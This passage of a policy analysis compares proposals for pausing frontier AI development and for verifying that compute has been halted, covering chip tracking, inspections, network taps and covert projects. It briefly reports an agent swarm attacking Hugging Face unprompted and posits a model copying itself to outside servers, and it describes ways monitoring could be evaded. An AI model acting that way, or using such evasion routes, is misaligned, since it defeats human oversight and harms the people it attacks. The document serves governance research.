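American compute falls from ten times China's to less than twice China's. The starting figures give the United States a larger lead than some estimates of the present do. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the American share of compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. From that baseline, China would gain five percentage points rather than twelve.

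The United States would still have far more compute than before the deal. Even if the world stock stopped growing in 2034, 35% of it would be 21 billion H100-equivalents, about 94 times what the country had before. That could satisfy someone who cares mainly about prosperity, but relative compute matters more in a military rivalry, and the United States would give up most of its advantage.

### How likely do its authors think it is?

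Five of the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A between 3% and 15% in the accompanying comparison of plans, Hamamoto reports. They think the most likely course is Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, to which they give between 25% and 50%. Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20% for Plan A “or something like it”, and the looser wording may explain the higher figures. Kokotajlo had already changed his own estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare.

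Eli Lifland, another co-author, also estimated how well each plan would work if a government tried it from early 2029. He gave Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% for the race, but says he is “very much not confident” in the exact numbers. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, and calls it Russian roulette with everyone's lives. These are untestable guesses by people who wrote the plan.

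A plan with such low odds may still be a useful target if carrying out only part of it would help. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt, a third author, argues that verification and very strong transparency would achieve much of the benefit even if governments implemented the rest badly.

### Why not stop for longer?

Plan S is the authors' name for a long halt to training, and MIRI's draft treaty is one example. Both Plan A and Plan S begin by halting training. Plan A resumes it after about a year, while Plan S continues the halt for at least several years, perhaps decades. The authors consider Plan S a serious option, and they say in passages hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary* that its best version would also resume training eventually.

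They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down over time. Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an AI deal would collapse or lose much of its effect within five years. He thinks an early collapse would waste less under Plan A, because safety researchers would already have had better AIs to work with.

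These precedents don't clearly favour Plan A. The START treaties lasted long enough for either plan to be completed. Only the Iranian case supports the fear that a deal would collapse within a few years, and it is hard to say whether a deal between the United States and China would resemble it.

Covert projects are another reason for haste. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a country which hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever better AIs. A longer halt would give it that time. *Additional research for Plan A*, their list of open questions, says that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain quite uncertain. Ordinary technical progress also makes a long halt harder to enforce, because a laboratory might eventually train a dangerous model on hardware too small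 for inspectors to find.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people using AIs to research alignment to converge on wrong answers and then push ahead to superintelligence anyway. According to Mowshowitz, the best outcome Soares hopes for is that Plan A would turn up enough alarming evidence to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

Other critics point out that Plan S has a much simpler rule: nobody trains a new model until there is very strong agreement that it is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators in several countries must repeatedly decide which safety cases are good enough, while the companies keep their staff, chips and momentum. Lifland accepts that Plan A carries a higher risk of scaling too fast through a misjudgement. He thinks the risk of a deal collapsing outweighs this, but says Plan S might be the better choice if a deal were very unlikely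 to collapse.

Cheating by China would be easier to prove under the simple rule, because any new training run would be a violation. Under Plan A, an inspector who finds a large run still has to establish whether it breaks the rules. But Plan A gives both countries better AI and rapid growth while they stay in, so they have less reason to leave.

### Restricting chips instead of algorithms

Plan A slows the improvement of algorithms while the number of chips grows. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed the opposite, called Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and expect algorithms to keep improving, but more slowly for lack of compute. The participant thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

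Chips, factories and the machines that make chips are physical objects, so officials can control them without understanding research. Another participant illustrated the difficulty of regulating algorithms with a story. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data, and academics notice that its model has become subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. The participant doubted that regulating algorithms this way could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

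The same critic would go further and dismantle the industry, much as in the stricter plan that MIRI's researchers rejected. The critic estimates that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed deal.

One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would fall behind the public frontier under Plan A, but might be the only one making progress in a world that had given up advanced chips. The critic answered that most of the hidden chips would wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project anyway, and that governments that had blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

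A strict limit on new chips would also preserve the United States' very large share of existing compute. The US would find that easier to accept than Plan A's shares for 2040, but China would have much less reason to sign.

### Should companies have to publish their research?

Under total research transparency, the public could see nearly everything that a company's own researchers see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. The main exceptions in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* are customer data and model weights. Even the company's researchers could not look at the weights directly. The article opposes publishing weights because a covert project could use them to start an intelligence explosion, and because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.

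The post's author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and had just spent months collecting information from AI companies for a public report on risk. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the danger that AI might escape control, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Company lawyers vetted the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss everything they had learned, and when they could talk to more of their peers, they heard many points they hadn't considered.

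With full transparency, outsiders could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at rival companies, who know the most about the technology, could report violations as they happened. Each government could also check whether the other's companies were training secret loyalties into their models, which is a strong argument for transparency between two countries that distrust each other.

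Supporters also expect transparency to slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy at once. This argument is weaker, because being first is still worth something and many researchers want to publish. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion said that Romeo Dean, who led the plan's verification research, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

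Publication might also be dangerous. If researchers published a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, controls on data centres could not prevent its use. One critic would therefore limit advanced research to people with security clearances, punish anyone who disclosed it, and permanently station officials from the United States and China in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and each could use it without the other finding out.

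Compulsory publication would destroy much of the companies' intellectual property and give away a large part of the American lead over China. The METR author acknowledges both drawbacks and expects governments to settle for a weaker system in which independent auditors inspect the companies. This system would be easier to get through Congress, but China would have to trust the auditors.

Even complete transparency doesn't settle what happens when one country sees something it dislikes. Plan A's answer is “we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it”. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but complains that the plan has no actual decision procedures. MIRI's draft at least has a council, though its vetoes might cause trouble. Kokotajlo compares Plan A with the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, and imagines hundreds of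 officials on each side in constant contact. But those two governments were fighting a common enemy. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether a new method was dangerous, the country that wanted a ban would have to give way or threaten to end the deal.

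## What would have to be built now so that a halt could be triggered later?

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both restrict training soon after the United States and China sign. An off switch requires less at the start, since governments could prepare for a halt without committing to one.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that MIRI published in May 2025, Barnett and Scher define the off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, possibly for decades. They favour an eventual halt but see too little political will for one, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option.

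The term "off switch" can mislead. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard", and that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development. He distinguished today's applications of AI from the push towards superintelligence, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He wants governments to be able to impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" on that push if they ever find the political will, which he said they certainly lack now.

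### What governments would need to have ready

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions covering several possible futures, rather than a finished design. They admit that plans for an off switch still lack a concrete goal, but their questions suggest it would have five main parts.

Officials would need a register of AI chips so that they could find the ones they had to shut down. MIRI's later treaty gives countries 120 days to find and register their clusters, so a government that began after an alarm could take four months to finish. Officials would also need monitoring in the large data centres to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Alexander expected the inspection technology for Plan A to take a year or two.

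The third part is legal authority. Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, under which laws, and through what chain of command. The fourth is an international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fifth is practice. Governments would run war games, write emergency plans and keep several independent ways to cut off a data centre in case one method failed.

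Officials could use the switch to stop only some kinds of work, or to stop work for a short time. Barnett and Scher describe three stages: an emergency response, for example to a model that has escaped from its developer; a pause of months to years; and a moratorium of years or longer. The smallest useful version might cover the United States alone.

A mechanism that could halt only American AI development would bring back the China objection. Barnett and Scher think the United States could halt first and negotiate afterwards if its lead were large enough, but would otherwise need China to stop at the same time. By current measurements, the US lead is seven to nine months, which is how long negotiators would have.

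Open-weight models also limit how long a halt would remain an option. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind closed models at four months. If a closed model became good enough to do dangerous research, an open model might match it about four months later, and a halt at the leading laboratories could no longer contain the danger. An off switch would therefore need a legal power to stop companies from publishing some models. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so an American law would not be enough.

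### Who decides, on what evidence, and how late?

Barnett and Scher name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries as possible authorities for calling a halt. China would be unlikely to accept an American decision, and in the Security Council either government could veto a halt. A coalition would need a voting rule that both governments could accept.

The evidence for a halt could come from tests of what a model can do. The agenda's candidate triggers include an AI that speeds up AI research fivefold and any model whose public release would make an off switch impossible to implement. Evidence could also come from a warning shot, an accident serious enough to reveal the danger but small enough to survive.

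But people interpret accidents differently. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. Trump said that people raising such dangers were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

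A false alarm would be expensive and make the next alarm less credible, but a late one might be useless. Barnett and Scher conclude that the decision to halt has to rest partly on forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, and forecasts are easier to dispute than test results. If Amodei's estimate and Alexander's are both about right, a government that started work on inspection technology after the Hugging Face attack would probably finish too late for the swarm Amodei fears.

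### What if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed?

The Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024 and published a fuller version in 2025. Under the treaty, AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would judge when AI had come too close to escaping human control. Developers whose models exceeded a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. If an international network of the institutes found the risks unacceptable, it could pause development, ideally in military as well as civilian projects.

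The 2024 proposal would let a laboratory go on building more general AI if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. The proposal takes this figure from nuclear safety, although the Observatory's later work cites an American goal for reactor core damage that is five times looser. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on AI escaping control, so two competent institutes could study the same model and reach very different estimates.

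Suppose an American company's new model sometimes copies itself to outside servers during tests. The Chinese institute calls the risk unacceptable and the American institute calls it acceptable, so whether development stops depends on the voting rule. To see how much the rule matters, assume for illustration that each institute would flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

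| Who can trigger a halt | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either institute alone | 96% | 19% |
| Both institutes together | 64% | 1% |
| Any two of three, with a neutral third institute | 90% | 3% |

If two institutes each miss 20% of dangerous models and either can trigger a halt, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of those models get through. Requiring both to agree would stop only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). A third institute would provide most of the protection with few false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because institutes that use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes.

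The calculation also assumes that the institutes are honest. The Observatory values their independence from the mostly private AI laboratories, but they are not independent of their own governments. If the American institute never flagged a leading American model, a rule requiring both institutes to agree would never stop one. If either institute could act alone, China could stop the leading American model whenever it liked. A neutral institute would help only if both governments trusted it. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post promoting the treaty acknowledges that the existing network leaves out China.

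A short automatic halt might reduce the harm from disagreement. MIRI's draft lets the Director-General tighten the training limits for thirty days without prior approval. If either institute could stop a model for thirty days while both ran more tests, a 19% rate of false alarms would delay the average safe model by less than six days. But the governments would still have to agree on what to do afterwards, and one that wanted to hold back its rival could raise a new concern each time a halt ended.

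### What AI companies have promised

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The tools are for use if a slowdown becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

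The signatories therefore promise nothing about their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but that doesn't oblige them to slow down either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers the lack of commitment a strength, because people who disagree about the size of the risk can all support getting ready. By one count he quotes, almost 10% of Anthropic's employees and about 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the first evening. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the text was too soft. He objected in particular to its references to security measures, which he considers futile once AI begins to improve itself in earnest.

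The statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It names no country and places no duty on Chinese developers. The prominent signatories in these accounts come from American companies and from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google.

Amodei's September essay goes further, but only its first step is a commitment. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like its employees' access, so they could check whether it follows its safety practices. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Only the third step involves China. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones “to the extent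 this is possible”.

Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, followed by tests before release. A speed limit on AIs that improve themselves would be harder. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* reports that he ranks a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or a full pause, as the hardest. His essay states that pacing does not mean halting training.

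In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development “both infeasible and undesirable”. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the danger, not on what its rivals do.

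No leading company appears to have promised to stop if all its rivals stop. A company could make this promise without losing its lead, because it would have to stop only if everyone else did. The promise would also show whether China is the main obstacle. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. He suspects Amodei would still oppose it. If so, a deal with China would remove only one of Amodei's three reasons for carrying on.

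### Why a China hawk might help to build it

An off switch leaves American companies free to work at full speed until someone uses it. It also suits people who think the United States should save its lead for the most dangerous period. They argue that slowing down earlier would narrow the gap with China and leave less time for a halt during that period. Barnett and Scher add that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI, so people who doubt that AI will escape control could still support it.

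The tools needed for a halt overlap most with those for export enforcement. Officials need to know where chips are to keep them out of China, and they would need the same information to halt AI development. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) defended export controls as a way to preserve American advantages in a race that the United States must win.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan American bill against the smuggling of advanced AI chips, would require some of this tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill became law to require a way of detecting whether exported chips had been diverted to a forbidden destination. The department could choose the method, such as a location signal from the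 chip or periodic inspections.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements “new, untested, and potentially infeasible”. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, “yeah, of course we can do this”, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

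In early December 2026 the act was not yet law, but its prospects were good. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it, along with two other bills on chip sales, to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. As of November, the Trump administration had endorsed none of the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign them anyway because he wants the military spending that comes with them, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

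Even if it passes, the act would supply only a small part of an off switch. It covers only exported chips, not those China makes for itself. Most of the world's AI compute is American, and many of those chips never leave the country. Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing, and the act gives nobody the power to turn it off. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the act doesn't require random inspections, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

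The overlap also causes problems in Beijing. Amodei wants talks with China, but he also wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from it and insists that a slowdown must not let it take the lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The South China Morning Post article instead suggests that shared control of computing power could replace the American restrictions after a deal. That would make the off switch more attractive to China but much less attractive to hawks.

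The claim that preparing for a halt would not reduce the American lead is therefore strongest for measures the United States can take at home. A domestic chip register, emergency powers and rehearsals would give China nothing. Joint inspections, however, would let foreign inspectors into American data centres, so hawks would have reason to object long before anyone proposed a halt.

### Misuse, delay and haste

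A government that could halt dangerous AI could also shut down a competitor. Even in their favoured scenario, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian order as medium, but the risks of lost control, misuse and war as low. They worry about hackers, officials who seize the off switch without authority, and a misaligned AI that uses it to turn off other AIs. Their remedy is a treaty with the same obligations for everyone and collective enforcement.

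Equal obligations would make it harder for one country to use the switch against another, but would do less to restrain a president who used emergency powers against a company he disliked. Congress could write those powers narrowly and provide for quick court review, but each extra approval takes time. As with the two institutes, safeguards against misuse would also make the switch harder to use when the danger is real.

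Governments might also build the means to halt AI development and never use them. One reader of the 2024 treaty proposal complained that it meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Barnett and Scher cite the bans on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, but concede that many banned technologies offered only modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to become extremely valuable to businesses and armies before it becomes too dangerous to develop, so governments would have to give up the most just when the world needed a halt. Two governments could agree in advance that development stops at a certain level unless both vote to continue, so that doing nothing would at least be safe. But a government that expected to refuse a halt would probably not sign such an agreement.

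The opposite worry is that governments will build very little until they panic. In a scenario from September 2026, a president suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and summons the heads of the AI companies and his security advisers. In this “scramble”, the companies have no good plan for slowing down and nobody knows what to offer China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to bring into effect, but the time available in the scenario would be closer to that of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days.

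The president would have to use whatever verification already existed, mainly spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. The scenario recommends a rough interim deal that buys time for better technology. It estimates that fewer than 100 people now work full time on verifying limits on frontier AI, and that a crisis could multiply this number by a hundred or a thousand. On this view, today's specialists should leave elaborate tamper-proof hardware and cryptographic proofs for later and work on things officials could use and trust within days, such as chip accounts, inspection rules and a negotiating position towards China.

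This is sensible advice about priorities, but it would leave the first deal with weak verification. Hawks who expect China to cheat would have to accept that deal in the middle of an emergency. The scenario relies on the American lead to make up for that weakness, based on a guess that China would need ten to fourteen months to reach the point where the United States stopped. If Alexander is right that inspection technology takes one to two years, the lead could run out before the better checks were ready.

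## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

During a halt, both countries would still have large data centres full of working chips. Each government would need to know that the other's declared data centres were not training new models, and that the other had no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides verification into the same two tasks. Engineers have plausible designs for monitoring a data centre that inspectors can enter. Finding a hidden one is a separate problem, which gets harder as the site gets smaller.

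### Watching declared data centres

The simplest method is to send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now, with the strongest precedent in existing treaties. But inspections take a lot of staff, and occasional visits don't provide continuous monitoring. Some of the work could be done remotely through video tours, in which an auditor directs the camera to confirm that the chips are in the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes these tours as relatively established. It also suggests using export enforcement to try out methods that a later AI agreement would need.

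Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were computing, because MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both let companies keep running their existing models, and the chips that serve customers can also train new ones. Counting the chips would not show which they were doing. If the agreement closed the data centre instead, inspectors would only need to confirm that the power was off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

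AI chips could themselves provide some of the evidence. Many already have security features that control which software they start with and protect data during processing. Future chips could also record their work for a confidential check. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most precise evidence, but each country would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

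Cankaya therefore proposes a system in which neither country has to trust the other's chips:

1. Engineers fit network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world.
2. The taps turn each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Only the hashes go to the inspecting country.
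3. The owner of the data centre keeps the original data, or keeps whatever is necessary to reproduce it.
4. The inspecting country later picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers on the same site.
5. Those computers repeat the recorded calculation, compare the results, and report only whether the work was permitted.

The taps themselves could be rigged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a tap design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust, because its processors check each other's hashes.

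Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the owner, whatever the size of the data centre. An owner who kept cheating at that rate would have less than one chance in 100,000 of passing four such audits.

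The arithmetic works only if the taps capture all the data. Data that left the building some other way wouldn't create a false record for inspectors to find, so the design also needs guards, sensors and shielding. Training is also harder to monitor than ordinary use. Chips that serve customers can work in groups of a few hundred, and taps around each group would record the text going in and out. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors would have to put the taps around the whole cluster or pay for much faster taps inside it. A halt makes this easier in one respect, because inspectors need only establish that permitted work accounts for everything the chips did.

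Power meters and similar sensors could provide a separate check. Analysts would use a data centre's electricity use to estimate how much computing its chips had done, then compare the estimate with what the owner declared. If the declared work made up only 60% of the estimate, the owner would have to account for the rest. Owners could add these sensors to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues list estimating computing from power use as an unsolved problem.

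All of these methods need somewhere to examine secret data without exposing it. Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend a data centre that both countries have verified and that can run confidential checks for them (*Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Cankaya would instead put at least three small clusters in each monitored data centre, one trusted by each country and one by a third party, and release a result only when their outputs match. One nuclear precedent is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

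Cryptography might eventually make the sealed computers unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, an owner can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. In a demonstration that Cankaya cites, one chip took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small language model had processed about 2,000 fragments of text correctly. That is too slow for checking every calculation, but checking random samples might be practical.

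### How much of this exists?

| Method | Main use | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Declared sites | Usable now | Cannot see what chips compute |
| Network taps | Declared sites | Commercial taps exist; versions for rival states are designs | Data may bypass them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Declared sites | Suitable sensors may exist; the analysis is unsolved | Power use is an indirect measure |
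| Security features in chips | Declared sites | Basic versions are common | Neither side trusts the other's chips |
| Shared facility for private checks | Declared sites | Design with nuclear precedents | A leak would expose secrets |
| Chip and factory accounting | Undeclared chips | Partial records exist | Past sales are hard to trace |
| Satellites | Undeclared chips | Usable now for large sites | Small sites look ordinary |
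| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Both | Usable now | Nobody knows how much they would miss |

Engineers have begun to test some parts of a verification system. Two AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so an honest owner could fail an audit. Cankaya has written software that reproduces these rounding errors exactly, and demonstrated it on a model with four billion weights. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments in verifiably wiping a computer's memory. The inspector fills the memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then asks for random pieces to confirm that the data is still there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks.

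In another demonstration, an AI inspector built on Anthropic's Claude used readings such as power and temperature to tell training from ordinary use. These demonstrations tested components under friendly conditions. Nobody appears to have built the whole system yet, and before relying on it, a government would want experts to spend a long time attacking it.

Estimates of when verification could be ready vary. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated one to two years for Plan A. Harack and colleagues think countries could verify rules for data centres “within a few years” if they made a serious effort. They rate such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of work. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect that countries could get round the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

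Part of the difference is that the Oxford report deliberately addresses a harder problem. It assumes that developers can train models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that even secret military uses of AI need detailed checks. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months for owners to install a system is a design requirement, not a forecast. A halt that began this year would have to rely on inspectors, spies and sales records.

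None of these reports gives a total cost. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it covers, and ideally less than 1%. At the price MIRI's researchers gave for 16 H100s in 2025, a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, so those limits would be about $310 million and $31 million. Cankaya adds that much higher costs would be sensible if the alternative were losing control of AI.

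### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. Inspectors with no way to find hidden chips would see only what each country chose to show them.

New chips are the easier part to check. So few companies are involved in making them that inspectors could follow them from the factory, as MIRI's draft requires. AI chips depend on TSMC, on the three companies that make their fast memory, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

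Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that house about 15%, although it looked only for large, visible sites. Of the 4.5 million chips it couldn't trace to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be tracked, because it assumes that inspectors would have customer records from the chip companies.

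Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about ten megawatts of electricity and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite evidence that a program classifying satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The table gives their descriptions of sites by size. The last column uses MIRI's assumptions about chip speed and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

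| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to match GPT-5's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a small building | 77 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 21 years |

A site just too small for satellites to detect could therefore match GPT-5's training compute in under three months. MIRI's draft sets its threshold at 16 chips, far below anything in the table. Inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on chip accounting and informants to enforce it.

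Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of ten megawatts stands out, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also have one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate satellite surveillance as feasible within a year, but doubt that it could distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. They also warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to report their own location reliably.

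All of this assumes that no government is trying to hide its computing sites. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A project at the upper end could match GPT-5's training compute in about eight days. Their ten-megawatt threshold comes from a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

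The best way to find a hidden project may be through the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs new technology. A large project involves builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. How well this works depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. It would probably work better in the United States than in China, where reporting a secret state project to foreigners would be much riskier. An American hawk could reasonably object that an agreement relying on informants would expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating.

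### What could a hidden 1.5% do?

Plan A's figures are somewhat reassuring. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%. If inspectors track 98.5% of China's chips, the untracked 1.5% amounts to 0.12% of the world's compute, and the United States has about 667 times as much.

The advantage stays large under less favourable assumptions. The ratio would be 333 to one if the shares were 75% and 15%, as another estimate puts them, and 100 to one if inspectors tracked only 90% of China's chips in Plan A.

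With a world stock of 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, the hidden chips would number 336,000. One of the plan's authors has used a figure of about 500,000 for a covert project. Under Plan A, either project would soon be far behind, because declared companies resume training and the stock grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, about 180,000 times the hidden 336,000.

A full halt removes this protection. The United States would still have its 224 million H100-equivalents, but it couldn't use them to train a better model. A covert project would only have to reach the fixed amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous or decisive, rather than overtake American models that keep improving. The number of idle American chips would not affect how soon it got there.

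At the speed and utilisation that MIRI's researchers assume, 336,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. They could reach MIRI's limit for one training run, 10²⁴ FLOP, in 50 minutes, and GPT-5's estimated training compute in 55 hours. In a year they could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, 160 times the GPT-5 estimate. Nobody knows how much compute a decisive model would need, so the table covers several possibilities.

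| Compute needed for a decisive model | Time for 336,000 hidden H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 35 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 11 months |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 9.5 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 95 years |

Better algorithms would shorten all these times. Plan A estimates that a project with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade, which is close to the third row. If the second row is right, tracking 98.5% of the chips isn't nearly enough for a long halt. To keep a covert project from reaching 10²⁸ FLOP within ten years, inspectors would have to limit it to about 32,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.14% of China's stock in the scenario, so they would need to track 99.86% of it. A site of that size is also within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might be able to conceal.

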